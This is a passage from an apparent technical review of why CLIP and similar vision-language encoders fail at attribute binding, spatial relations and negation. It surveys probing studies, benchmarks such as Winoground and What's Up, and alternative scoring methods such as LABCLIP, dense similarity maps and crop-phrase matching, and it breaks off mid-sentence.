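Koishigarina and colleagues used a visual search task to test whether CLIP's image vectors show if a picture of many green spheres and red cubes also contains a red sphere. Psychologists call this conjunctive search because only the target's combination of colour and shape is unique. For each number of objects, the researchers trained a linear classifier on ViT-L/14's image vectors from 800 images and tested it on 100. Accuracy was above 80% for up to 35 objects, and the same was true for a version with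 coloured letters. Accuracy stayed at chance when they instead used CLIP's match score with captions that did or did not mention a red sphere. A classifier trained on vectors from an untrained CLIP did no better than chance.

Koishigarina and colleagues argue that a bag of features would barely change when one red sphere joins the scene. In principle, a linear classifier could still detect the sphere from exact counts, without any binding. Without the red sphere, there are as many red things as cubes, and with it there is one more red thing than there are cubes. With 35 objects, though, the classifier would need an image vector that distinguishes 17 red things from 18, which seems unlikely for a model that has trouble counting. The classifier more plausibly relies on some record of the combination of red and sphere.

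Koishigarina and colleagues adapted the task from *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024), which used it to test models that answer questions in text. Campbell and colleagues start from the binding problem in cognitive science, which arises when the same feature detectors have to represent several objects at once. People usually solve it by attending to one object at a time. When they have to answer too quickly for that, they sometimes report a red square in a display that contained a green square and a red circle.

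The multimodal models of 2024 made similar mistakes. GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 always found a target with a unique colour, however many other objects surrounded it. On conjunctive search, where only a combination of features identifies the target, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and did much worse as the number grew. Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to list every object in a scene, and measured the risk of confusion by counting feature triplets. A triplet is a group of three objects in which one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets, where a misplaced feature could produce an object that was never there, such as a yellow X.

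These experiments are old, and because they tested complete multimodal systems, they cannot show that the failure lies in the image encoder. LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model that uses CLIP ViT-L/14 to process images, did very badly on the search task, even though a linear classifier succeeded on the pooled vectors of the same encoder. At least some of LLaVA's trouble must therefore come from how it uses the image information.

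Campbell and colleagues also conclude that binding errors are a sign of compositional representations. A model could avoid the errors by keeping a separate direction for every combination of colour and shape. With 8 colours and 3 shapes that takes 24 directions, but the number grows with every new colour or shape, and what the model learns about red cubes would not help it with red cones. Reusing one direction for "red" across all objects is more efficient and generalises better, but the representations of two objects in the same scene can then interfere with each other.

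Huang and colleagues probed several pretrained Vision Transformers and found that the class token, which serves as CLIP's image summary, held less than half of the binding information in a scene with several objects. The patch embeddings together held almost all of it, and a probe with a simplified form of attention could read it out. Recovering binding information is more demanding than identifying colours, because the probe has to work out which of all the possible objects are present and which are absent. The class token could hold more than the probes recovered, but a large underestimate is less likely because the researchers tried several types of probe, including deep networks.

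Most of the binding information that the class token did hold was quadratic, meaning that a probe has to multiply pairs of the vector's entries to read it and cannot use a weighted sum of single entries. The match score cannot use this information to choose between two captions, whatever the text encoder produces, because the difference between their scores, $x \cdot (y - y')$, is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$.

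### Caption vectors for ordinary sentences

In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023), Amita Kamath, Jack Hessel and Kai-Wei Chang trained a decoder to reconstruct captions from their text embeddings alone. They wrote captions ranging from single objects, through objects with properties, to several interacting objects. CLIP's text encoder did worse on the more compositional captions, including those with relations, attribute binding, counting and negation. Some other text encoders did much better, so encoding a caption as a single vector can't be the only reason for CLIP's losses.

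Reconstructing a caption is a harder test than telling two captions apart, because the decoder must recover every word, while a colour probe only has to choose among eight options. But a decoder that has learned ordinary English can guess the word order of many captions from the words alone, since a person riding a horse is far more common than the reverse. Kamath and colleagues treat recoverability as necessary but not sufficient for matching captions to images. If the caption vector doesn't record who is riding whom, no image encoder can make up for it, but the match can still fail even when the vector does record it.

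In 2022, Diwan and colleagues tested how well models distinguish the two captions in each Winoground item. They used automatic tools to produce up to 22 variants of each caption, using synonyms, slang, paraphrases and translations into German and back. For each item, a linear classifier then tried to separate the variants of one caption from those of the other. It separated them perfectly for 81.3% of items in LXMERT and 84.7% in UNITER, averaged over the models' layers, but for only 3.5% in CLIP.

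The CLIP figure probably reflects the classifier rather than a text encoder that confuses the captions. Each item has fewer than 50 variants, and the vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so some plane can almost always divide the variants perfectly, even if their labels are random. Yet when Diwan and colleagues assigned the variants to two sets at random, the classifier never divided them perfectly for CLIP. Its settings let it accept errors when a perfect division would leave only a very narrow gap between the sets. In the few cases where it did divide CLIP's variants perfectly using the real labels, the gap averaged 0.13, against 1.9 for LXMERT. The result therefore shows that CLIP places the variants close together, but it is weak evidence about whether the vectors contain the distinction.

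In a second, more informative experiment, Diwan and colleagues trained one nonlinear probe across many items to decide which of two captions matches a paraphrase, then tested it on items it had not seen. With CLIP's text embeddings, the probe beat chance by about 10 percentage points. The embeddings therefore hold some information about who is doing what in these sentences, but most of the task remains unsolved. Some of the paraphrases were also poor (one tool turned "cat" into "device"), which would make the task harder for any probe.

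When Diwan and colleagues combined each image's score for the original caption with its scores for rewordings of that caption, CLIP's Text Score on Winoground fell slightly, from 27.50% to 27.25%. Captions that share fewer words are easier to tell apart as text, but CLIP was no better at matching them to the right images.

The text encoder also reacts to changes that have nothing to do with meaning. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) ranked about a million video frames for each of 190 queries from a video search competition, before and after small edits to the query. It scored instability from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common, then divided the score by how far the edit had moved the text vector. By this measure, CLIP models were most unstable under trivial edits such as changes to punctuation. Adding a full stop to a query was enough to change which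 frames came up.

This sensitivity is a problem for swapped captions because the difference $y - y'$ between them is usually small, and part of it may come from surface features of the wording that have no counterpart in the image. But the study measured changes in rankings and did not check whether the new rankings were worse. It is also weak evidence about word order, because the researchers shuffled only queries already cut down to keywords or nouns. They did not shuffle full sentences, since that would have destroyed the grammar.

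The choice of text encoder affects the result. EVA02-L14, one of the models in the study, encodes text with the language model Llama 3. Its rankings changed less after paraphrasing than those of the standard CLIP models, but it was among the worst when the researchers reduced the queries to keywords. A stronger language model may be more sensitive to the grammar of a query, which would help with word order but make it worse at handling the short phrases that people often type into a search box.

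### Images that CLIP places close together

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for visibly different pictures that CLIP's image encoder embeds almost identically. They searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an image encoder that learns from pictures alone. They chose 150 of these pairs and wrote simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Of the multimodal models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini got both questions about a pair right more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

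The researchers sorted the differences into nine categories and built a smaller test for dual encoders, MMVP-VLM, with 15 image pairs per category. A model passes a pair if it matches both images with their descriptions. The table gives results for four models, in per cent. DFN and EVA02 are two other families of dual encoders, and the EVA02 model in the table has about five billion parameters.

| Model | All nine | Colour and appearance | State and condition | Position and relation | Orientation and direction |
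|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 19.3 | 53.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE/14+ | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 37.8 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 39.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |

Larger models and more training data improved scores on colour and state, but scores on position and orientation stayed around or below the 25% expected from two independent guesses. Each category has 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by 6.7 points, and small differences between models are not meaningful. The comparison is also unfair to OpenAI's ViT-L/14, because Tong and colleagues selected the original pairs to fool that model. Some of SigLIP's lead may come from this choice.

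Two image embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.95 can still differ measurably. If both have length one, they are 0.32 apart, compared with 1.41 for vectors at right angles. A probe could use that difference if it follows a consistent direction across pairs. The pairs therefore show that CLIP's similarity score gives little weight to details such as the way a dog is facing, but not whether a probe could recover those details.

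Tong and colleagues give two reasons to think that CLIP's features lack some details altogether. The first is that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two multimodal models built on CLIP, tended to fail in the same categories as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7, though there were only nine categories. The second is more convincing. Mixing DINOv2's features into LLaVA made it better at the questions, up to a mixture of about three quarters DINOv2, but worse at following instructions, because DINOv2's features have no link to language. If CLIP's features had already contained the details in a usable form, adding DINOv2's should have helped less.

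### Left, right, on and under

The colour results do not carry over to relations. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, took 820 photographs of household objects for the What's Up test, whose pairs Zhu and colleagues later used for joint matching. Each set of four shows the same two objects in four arrangements. In half of the test, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. In the other half, two objects stand on a black tabletop, one of them left of, right of, in front of or behind the other. The set-up and lighting barely change, and every arrangement appears equally often, so the fact that mugs are usually on tables doesn't help a model.

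In one test of spatial relations, a model must match a photograph to one of four captions that differ only in the preposition, so guessing would score 25%. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 31.0% and the larger ViT-L/14 scored 26.1%, while people scored 100%. On two further tests, which used pictures from existing collections with two captions each, CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 47.4% and 46.9%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the 18 models tested chose the same one or two prepositions for every picture.

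Such results could occur without any fault in the image vector if some captions tend to score higher regardless of the image. Kamath and colleagues checked this by estimating each caption's average score over a large set of unrelated images and subtracting it. The correction made little difference on What's Up, so this caption bias is not the main cause.

The researchers then tested the image vectors alone. If CLIP had a consistent direction for "on" as opposed to "under", subtracting the vector of a mug under a table from that of a mug on a table, then adding the vector of a bowl under a table, would give a vector close to that of a bowl on a table. They built 7,200 such analogies from 25 sets of photographs and checked whether the result was closer to the right picture than to the other three pictures of the bowl. Four CLIP models got this right 9% of the time on average. When the researchers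 ran the same test with colours, using photographs edited to make an object red, yellow, green or blue, the models were right 61% of the time.

The 9% is below the 25% expected from a random choice because the sum begins with the vector of the bowl under the table, which is one of the wrong answers. If the difference between the two mug pictures is small or points in an unhelpful direction, the result stays closest to that vector. The colour test has the same bias, but the models mostly got the right answer. This suggests that CLIP's image vectors have a fairly regular direction for each colour and nothing comparable for "on" and "under". The colour result is weaker evidence about binding, because only one object in each edited picture changes colour, so the test doesn't require matching two colours to the right objects.

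Other results suggest that the image vectors hold at least some spatial information. "Behind" is rare in web captions, while "background" is common. Kamath and colleagues therefore used the photographs with one object in front of another to test two CLIP models trained on web images from LAION. With captions that used "behind", the models chose correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With captions of the form "a mug with a bowl in the background", they chose correctly 67% of the time. The photographs were the same, so the image vectors must contain some information about depth that the models don't use when the caption says "behind". The researchers found no other common word that worked in the same way.

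Left and right may be harder to recover from the embeddings than colour. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained LABCLIP on swapped attributes, its accuracy on What's Up stayed at 31%. When they trained it on half of the What's Up data, its accuracy on the other half rose to 54%. LABCLIP's linear map can only use what is already in the vectors, so the encoders record something about position. But the two halves come from the same photo sessions, which may have inflated the score, and 54% is far below the near-perfect accuracy of the colour probes.

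Training the encoders themselves on prepositions also gave poor results. Kamath and colleagues collected four million web captions with spatial words and gave each one a hard negative with the opposite preposition. CLIP ViT-B/32 could not learn to tell the true caption from the false one and gave them almost the same score. Its training loss stayed at about 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the hard negatives. Larger versions of CLIP had the same problem. The architecture may be unable to represent such relations well, but the captions are also part of the cause. Many use "left" from the point of view of a person in the picture, or mention things that the picture does not show, so no encoder could learn a consistent rule from them.

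## Comparing two single vectors: what the match score loses

In simple scenes, probes can read colour binding from CLIP's separate image and text vectors, but the match score does not reflect it. If the comparison causes the problem, a different comparison should fix it without any change to the encoders. Some researchers have tested this by training a new scoring rule on the pooled embeddings. Others have used the vectors for separate image regions and words, which the ordinary score does not use. Their results conflict, mostly because they trained and tested on different things.

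### A matrix between the two vectors

Koishigarina and colleagues changed the comparison with a method they call LABCLIP, which multiplies the caption vector by a square matrix $A$ before taking the inner product:

$$s_A(I,T) = f(I)\cdot A\,g(T)$$

The encoders stay frozen, so training changes only the entries of $A$. For CLIP ViT-L/14, $A$ has about 590,000 entries, compared with 428 million weights in the whole model.

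A small example shows how a matrix could help. Suppose a scene has two animals and two colours, which can pair up in two ways. The image vector records the pairing as a step $\beta = \pm 1$ along a direction $u$, and the caption vector records it as a step $\gamma = \pm 1$ along a direction $v$:

$$x = \bar x + \beta u, \qquad y = \bar y + \gamma v$$

If $u$ and $v$ have length one and are at right angles to each other and to the shared parts $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, then $x \cdot y = \bar x \cdot \bar y$ for both pairings. The true and swapped captions tie, even though each vector contains the answer. With the matrix $A = \mathrm{Id} + \kappa\,u v^\top$, where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix and $\kappa$ is a positive number, the score becomes

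$$x\cdot A y = \bar x\cdot\bar y + \kappa\beta\gamma$$

and the true caption beats the swapped one by $2\kappa$.

Koishigarina and colleagues started $A$ at the identity, which leaves CLIP's score unchanged, and trained it with the contrastive objective. For every true caption, they added a hard negative to the batch, such as "blue cube and red sphere" for an image of a red cube and a blue sphere. The table shows results for ViT-L/14 on new test scenes, in per cent. The middle columns show how often the true caption scored higher than the swapped one, where guessing gives 50%. The last two show how often the true caption ranked first among all the captions in the dataset.

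| Scenes | CLIP, true or swapped | LABCLIP, true or swapped | CLIP, ranked first | LABCLIP, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58 | 95 | 36 | 93 |
| PUG:SPAR | 53 | 97 | 9 | 91 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 94 | 6 | 90 |

Koishigarina and colleagues checked this explanation directly by comparing the weights of the image and caption probes from the previous section. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was only 0.09 to 0.20 before they applied the linear map, and 0.65 to 0.78 after. The two encoders therefore recorded colour binding along mostly different directions, and the map brought those directions closer together.

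The matrix may have learned a list of matching pairs, one for each of CLEVR's 24 coloured shapes, instead of a general rule. This would explain its score of 1.29% on colour-object pairs held out from training. Fully fine-tuned CLIP scored lower on that test, at 0.25%, so the failure is not specific to linear maps.

### The same matrix on photographs

Koishigarina and colleagues also trained the matrix on real captions from COCO and from CC3M, a set of three million web images. These captions have no fixed format, so they made hard negatives by shuffling nouns and adjectives. The table gives the percentage accuracy for ViT-B/32, including a version trained on COCO without hard negatives.

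| Test | CLIP | COCO, no hard negatives | COCO | CC3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO attribution | 63 | 64 | 69 | 68 |
| ARO relations | 63 | 59 | 82 | 78 |
| ARO order, Flickr30k | 60 | 42 | 84 | 83 |
| ARO order, COCO | 48 | 32 | 81 | 73 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 62 | 69 | 74 | 68 |
| Right COCO photograph ranked first | 30 | 41 | 41 | 34 |

These gains are weaker evidence than the synthetic ones, because a matrix can strengthen the text-only shortcut in such tests. Let $\hat\mu$ be the direction of the average image embedding, and suppose $A$ contains the term $\hat\mu\,w^\top$ for some vector $w$. That term adds $(x\cdot\hat\mu)(w\cdot y)$ to the score, which depends almost entirely on the caption because most images have a similar component along $\hat\mu$.

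The results fit this concern. The large gains on ARO appear only when training includes shuffled captions, and ARO's wrong captions come from similar shuffling. On SugarCrepe's swaps, LABCLIP scored 74%, no better than the captioner that never sees the image, which scored 74% to 78%. LABCLIP may still have learned some binding from photographs, but better judgement of wording could also explain its scores on these tests. In the synthetic scenes, both captions follow the same template, so judging the wording helps much less.

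Unlike mean-erasure, the method does not need both candidate captions, so a search engine can keep its stored image vectors and apply $A$ to each new query. But the matrix made CLIP worse at recognising single objects. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56% to 46% with the COCO matrix and to 51% with the CC3M matrix.

### When an embedding is the sum of its parts

*Is CLIP ideal?* is more pessimistic and concludes that retraining CLIP or putting a learned score on top of its embeddings cannot fix the problem. Its proof assumes that the embedding of a picture with two objects is the sum of the embeddings of the separate objects, scaled to length one, and that adding an attribute to an object shifts the object's embedding slightly toward the attribute's text embedding.

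Write $d$ and $c$ for the embeddings of a dog and a cat, and $b$ and $w$ for those of the words "black" and "white". The second assumption gives

$$\text{black dog} = (1-\delta)\,d + p\,b, \qquad \text{white cat} = (1-\delta)\,c + q\,w$$

where $\delta$ is small. The sizes $p$ and $q$ depend only on the angle between object and attribute. If "black" is equally close to dogs and cats, and so is "white", then a white dog is $(1-\delta)d + q\,w$ and a black cat is $(1-\delta)c + p\,b$. Before scaling, the two pictures are

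$$\underbrace{(1-\delta)d + p\,b}_{\text{black dog}} + \underbrace{(1-\delta)c + q\,w}_{\text{white cat}} \;=\; \underbrace{(1-\delta)d + q\,w}_{\text{white dog}} + \underbrace{(1-\delta)c + p\,b}_{\text{black cat}}$$

The two pictures have the same embedding, so no scoring rule could tell them apart.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that embeddings are additive. The paper derives this assumption by choosing the embedding that is as similar as possible to the objects in the picture and as dissimilar as possible to all others. Its requirement for recognising objects is weaker. A picture of a dog and a cat only has to score higher with "dog" than with the name of an absent animal, so its embedding could also contain a component that records the pairing.

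Adding a fifth dimension to the word-sum model shows that cosine similarity between single vectors can reflect binding, at least in a small world like this one. For both images and captions, the vector for a black dog and a white cat becomes $(1,1,1,1,\tfrac12)$, and the vector for the swapped scene becomes $(1,1,1,1,-\tfrac12)$. After scaling to unit length, a matching pair scores 1 and a swapped pair scores $3.75/4.25 \approx 0.88$. Each picture still scores much higher with "dog" than with an absent animal that has its own dimension.

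The supplement to *Is CLIP ideal?* tests whether the result holds with random noise in the embeddings, and the embeddings of the two swapped scenes stay almost identical. But random noise is a poor model of binding, because binding would change the vector in a consistent way. The probes and LABCLIP show that CLIP's vectors contain such a consistent component for colours. The proof is better read as explaining why the embeddings of swapped scenes end up close together than as showing that they must be identical.

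### How close CLIP comes to averaging

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, measured how nearly CLIP behaves like a sum, using captions that join two objects with words such as "and", "or" and "neither". They split the caption vector $t$ into two parts:

$$t = t_{\text{span}} + t_\perp$$

The first part is a weighted sum of the vectors for the two objects, each taken alone. The second part is the remainder, which must include the effect of the joining word.

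With CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO photographs, the two objects had almost equal weights in the first part. The score for "A and B" correlated more closely with the average of the separate scores for A and B (0.82) than with the lower of the two (0.74). The lower score would be the better guide, because an image has to contain both objects to match the caption. Changing "and" to "or" changed the ranking of images about as much as rewording the caption did.

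The consequence is clearest with negation. For a caption such as "no umbrella", an image without an umbrella scored higher than an image with one only 11.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Versions of CLIP retrained to handle negation reached at most 19.0%.

Alshehri and colleagues then multiplied $t_\perp$ by a growing factor to test whether the missing information was present but too weak. For "no A", the success rate rose from 12% to about 66%, so the caption vector did contain a usable signal, and the main fault was that the match score gave it too little weight. For "neither A nor B", the same step did not help. $t_\perp$ alone put the right kind of image ahead only 17% of the time, so the main fault was in the text embedding, which pointed the wrong way.

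Their remedy is to score each object separately with the frozen encoders and combine the scores by explicit logical rules. If $p$ is the evidence that an umbrella is present, "no umbrella" gets $1-p$, a rule that was right 88.7% of the time. This approach needs no training, but it would not by itself distinguish swapped captions, because "a black dog and a white cat" and "a white dog and a black cat" mention the same four concepts. Scoring "black dog" as a unit does not help either if the image vector only encodes that black, white, a dog and a cat are all present.

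### Comparing every word with every patch

A score can avoid this mixing by keeping the parts of the image and caption separate. *Is CLIP ideal?* proposes dense cosine similarity maps, which compare every token embedding with every patch embedding. With up to 30 caption tokens and 196 image patches plus the class token, each map is a 30 by 197 grid. A small convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in a grid, turns the map into one score. The encoders stay frozen, and the network trains on roughly 20,000 examples that include swapped captions, most with a wrong image to match.

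The rows for relation phrases such as "left of" looked much the same whether the caption was right or wrong, so the researchers also replaced each one with a fixed row of random numbers. The network therefore always receives the same pattern for the same relation. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for CLIP ViT-B/16 and for the version of the network trained on COCO.

| Test | Chance | CLIP | Dense maps |
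|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR colour binding, single-object captions | 25 | 20.2 | 39.9 |
| ARO attribution | 50 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
| What's Up | 25 | 30.5 | 63.7 |
| Spatial captions, COCO | 50 | 48.9 | 72.4 |
| Spatial captions, Visual Genome | 50 | 51.5 | 67.0 |

Among networks trained on the synthetic set, one that used dense maps scored 62.6% on What's Up, or 48.6% without the fixed rows. A network that took only the two pooled embeddings scored 25.4% and a fine-tuned CLIP scored 25.5%, both about chance. The comparison with fine-tuning is unfair because the researchers used a learning rate of 0.001 for every network, and a rate that high can wipe out what a pretrained model has learned. Miranda and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a rate a thousand times smaller.

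The fixed rows account for a good part of the gain, but they also limit the method. A person or a language model has to identify the relation words, and "below" and "in front of" share a row because the map only covers positions in the two-dimensional image. On SugarCrepe's swapped-object test, which uses free-text captions, GPT-4o-mini picked out the relation words and simplified the sentences, but accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 63.8%. The system also has to store 197 vectors per image and run the network on every candidate pair.

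### Matching phrases to regions

Miranda and colleagues keep the cosine similarity but apply it to pieces of the image and caption. They introduced the method in 2025 and used it again in April 2026 as a test of whether the usual comparison is the bottleneck. It has four steps:

1. Cut the image into overlapping crops of six shapes, from 32 by 32 pixels up to the full 224 by 224. This makes 270 crops. Enlarge each one to the model's input size and encode it.
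2. Split the caption into phrases and keep the full caption as well. "A black cat and a white dog" gives "black cat", "white dog" and the whole sentence.
3. Compare every phrase with every crop and keep the highest cosine similarity for each phrase.
4. Average these highest values.

If $t_1,\dots,t_M$ are the phrases and $c_1,\dots,c_N$ the crops, the score is

$$s(I,T) = \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\,\max_{i}\,\cos\big(f(c_i),\,g(t_j)\big)$$

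This procedure requires no training. On BISCOR-CTRL, whose paired scenes differ only in a swapped property, it raised Group Scores as follows. Scores are percentages, and guessing gives 16.67%.

| Model | Average, cosine | Average, matching | Colour | Size | Material | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.4 | 24.9 | 76.5 | 4.7 | 15.7 | 2.5 |
| SigLIP 2, base | 4.5 | 47.6 | 94.9 | 7.1 | 68.3 | 20.2 |
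| SigLIP 2, giant | 4.8 | 56.4 | 96.2 | 18.1 | 91.7 | 19.7 |
| Perception Encoder, base | 8.5 | 44.7 | 91.3 | 16.9 | 55.5 | 15.3 |
| Perception Encoder, giant | 3.8 | 52.9 | 97.4 | 6.7 | 92.1 | 15.5 |

The phrases came from the scene annotations, but a standard grammar parser gave nearly the same results (25.5 for CLIP). The crops are essential, since in development runs by Miranda and colleagues, splitting only the caption left CLIP's Group Score on colour at about 1%, and adding the crops raised it to 74.9%.

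The method fails on size because enlarging a crop hides how big the object is. It fails on quantity because a crop can leave out some of the objects. If the picture has five spheres and the wrong caption mentions two, some crop probably shows exactly two, so the wrong phrase matches that crop well.

The colour results show that CLIP can recognise the colour of an isolated object. They are weak evidence that the vector for a whole scene binds colours to objects, because even the word-sum model would pass. A crop of the black dog has the vector $(1,0,1,0)$, which scores 1 with "black dog" and 0.5 with "white dog". The best match for "white dog" is the full image, at 0.71. The true caption then averages 1 and the swapped one about 0.80. A model that scores 0% with pooled embeddings would get every such item right with crops, because cropping removes the other object.

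Photographs are harder. The 2025 paper tested the method on BiVLC's 359 swaps and the 171 untagged Winoground items. Each cell shows the percentage score before and after matching.

| Model | BiVLC Text | BiVLC Image | BiVLC Group | Winoground Text | Winoground Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 46.5 → 44.6 | 16.2 → 22.6 | 13.7 → 17.0 | 32.2 → 26.3 | 9.4 → 8.8 |
| SigLIP 2, base | 55.4 → 54.6 | 16.4 → 29.8 | 13.7 → 24.5 | 41.0 → 43.3 | 11.7 → 17.0 |
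| SigLIP 2, giant | 57.1 → 56.3 | 9.2 → 36.5 | 7.8 → 29.8 | 42.7 → 41.5 | 15.2 → 18.1 |

On BiVLC, the models became better at choosing images but slightly worse at choosing captions. Much of the gain in Group Score therefore comes from smaller offsets between the two images, which mean-erasure also addresses. Miranda and colleagues found that SigLIP 2 gave generated pictures higher scores than photographs and that matching by parts narrowed this gap.

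Some of the remaining failures come from faulty phrases. A language model split the captions of these tests into phrases, and the researchers found faulty ones in 59% of the BiVLC items that SigLIP 2's giant version failed. Many Winoground captions also can't be split into useful phrases. For example, "a snake eats a bird" contains two bare nouns and a relation, and the swapped caption has the same nouns. On the 102 untagged items that do split, the Group Scores of the two SigLIP 2 models rose by 13.7 and 11.8 points, to 21.6% and 20.6%, while CLIP's rose by only 2.0 points.

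### A small transformer over the parts

Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn the alignment by itself, without hand-made crops and phrases. They fed the frozen patch and token embeddings of a dual encoder into a new four-layer transformer, which can attend across image and caption and produces one match score. The transformer has 13.3 million weights, 8.8% as many as CLIP. They trained it on COCO with a contrastive objective and no hard negatives.

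They also trained the same transformer on the two pooled embeddings. If extra computing power caused any improvement, this control should improve too. The table shows the results alongside those of a fully fine-tuned model that still uses cosine similarity. All scores are percentages, and the last three columns are Group Scores.

| Scorer | CLIP, SugarCrepe swaps | CLIP, BiVLC swaps | CLIP, BISCOR-CTRL | Perception Encoder, BISCOR-CTRL |
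|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, frozen encoders | 63.3 | 13.7 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Cosine, fine-tuned encoders | 68.9 | 20.9 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Transformer, pooled embeddings | 63.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Transformer, patches and tokens | 76.3 | 24.0 | 15.1 | 30.0 |

The transformer over patches and tokens improved on all of these tests, while the one over pooled embeddings did not. Training on photographs carried over to rendered scenes that look quite different, which did not happen when the encoders were fine-tuned. Adding automatically generated hard negatives to the training data raised CLIP's BiVLC swap score to 39.0% but slightly lowered its BISCOR-CTRL score, to 13.2%.

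This is good evidence that the parts hold information that is hard to get from the pooled vectors. It does not show that the parts are sufficient, since CLIP's 15.1% is still a little below the 16.67% expected from guessing, and only Perception Encoder scores clearly above that. The new transformer also makes the whole system a joint scorer, although a search could still reuse stored patch embeddings.

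The control with pooled embeddings is less conclusive. The transformer had to learn to compare the two vectors from scratch, and Perception Encoder's score fell from 8.5% to 1.9% when the transformer replaced cosine similarity. Since the transformer missed information that the cosine captured, it may also have missed other information in the same vectors.

### Trained scorers that fail on pooled vectors

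Anudeep and Poddar tried two further scorers on CLIP's pooled embeddings, and both gave poor results. One is a bilinear scorer with the same form as LABCLIP, $s(I,T) = x \cdot M y$, where $M$ is a trained matrix. They trained $M$ on ColorSwap and tested it on Winoground, where it raised the Group Score by 0.25 to 0.75 points, or one to three items out of 400.

Anudeep and Poddar also trained a probe on SugarCrepe, a network with two hidden layers that takes the image and caption vectors side by side and decides whether they match. On held-out images, it scored 51.5% on swapped attributes and 50.0% on swapped objects, where guessing gives 50%. They conclude that a better score needs more than the pooled embeddings.

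The probe's results only weakly support that conclusion. It scored 58.2% on replaced objects, while plain cosine similarity on the same vectors gets 90.9%, so the vectors clearly contained information that the probe failed to learn to use. One likely reason is that an inner product multiplies matching entries of the two vectors, while a network that receives them side by side has to learn those multiplications from the data. With about 656,000 weights and at most 3,000 image-caption pairs, the probe was unlikely to do so. The swapped-object category is also small, with 245 items, so the test covers only 49 images.

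The bilinear scorer avoids this problem because it begins as CLIP's own score. It more likely failed because of its training data. ColorSwap has only 1,000 examples, while $M$ has 262,144 entries. The examples also swap only colours, whereas more than half of Winoground's items swap relations. Even full training on ColorSwap did not transfer to Winoground, where the CLIP model that Burapacheep and colleagues trained got worse at choosing captions. The table compares these results with the others for pooled embeddings, in per cent.

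| Scorer on pooled embeddings | Trained on | Tested on | Chance | Cosine | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix (Koishigarina and colleagues) | CLEVR scenes | New CLEVR scenes | 50 | 58 | 95 |
| Matrix (Koishigarina and colleagues) | COCO | What's Up | 25 | 31 | 31 |
| Matrix (Koishigarina and colleagues) | Half of What's Up | The other half | 25 | 31 | 54 |
| Matrix (Anudeep and Poddar) | ColorSwap | Winoground, Group | 16.67 | 9.0 | 9.25–9.75 |
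| Network on both vectors (Anudeep and Poddar) | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe, swapped attributes | 50 | 64.0 | 51.5 |
| Network on both vectors (*Is CLIP ideal?*) | Synthetic scenes | What's Up | 25 | 30.5 | 25.4 |
| Transformer (Miranda and colleagues) | COCO | BISCOR-CTRL, Group | 16.67 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The matrices work when training and test data show the same kind of scene and contrast, and fail when either changes. In the strongest case, the training data already contained every colour-object pair. Winoground requires much broader generalisation, because almost every item has new objects, new words and a different kind of swap.

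The gap between synthetic scenes and photographs is harder to assess, because LABCLIP's tests on photographs have one image and two captions per item and allow shortcuts that use only the text. A fairer test would train the matrix on a large set of photographs with swapped captions and measure its Text Score on a test with two images per item. A clear gain on that test would show that pooled embeddings of ordinary photographs contain binding information that cosine similarity misses.

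Relations are a separate problem from colour binding, and a larger model trained on more data did better only on colour binding. Using ordinary cosine similarity, Delisle and Perona measured a Group Score on ColorSwap, which tests colour binding, of 8.7% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 and 32.0% for the much larger ViT-H/14, which was trained on two billion pairs from LAION. On What's Up, which tests position, the same two models scored 2.2% and 0.5%.

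Applying a matrix to the pooled embeddings did not close that gap, even when the matrix was trained on half of What's Up. The dense maps did better without training on any of the test's photographs, although their fixed rows for relation words helped somewhat. This suggests that pooling discards much of the information about where objects are, or at least leaves it in a form that a matrix cannot extract.

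## Scorers that read image and caption together

The experiments with frozen encoders suggest that CLIP's patch embeddings hold information about the arrangement of objects that is hard to get from the pooled vector. Multimodal language models process patch embeddings together with the words of a caption, so comparing them with CLIP helps show how much the single-vector design limits CLIP. Processing the two together is not enough by itself, since the joint scorers of 2022 were near chance on Winoground. More recent joint scorers, which are built on large language models, do much better.

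### A yes-or-no score from CLIP's patches

LLaVA-1.5 is useful for this comparison because its image features come from CLIP ViT-L/14. A two-layer network converts each patch embedding into a vector the same size as a word embedding, and the language model Vicuna-7B processes the converted patches followed by the text. Attention lets every word of the caption use information from every patch.

Anudeep and Poddar gave LLaVA-1.5 one image and one caption at a time and asked whether they matched. If $\ell_Y$ and $\ell_N$ are the log-probabilities of the answers "Yes" and "No", the match score is

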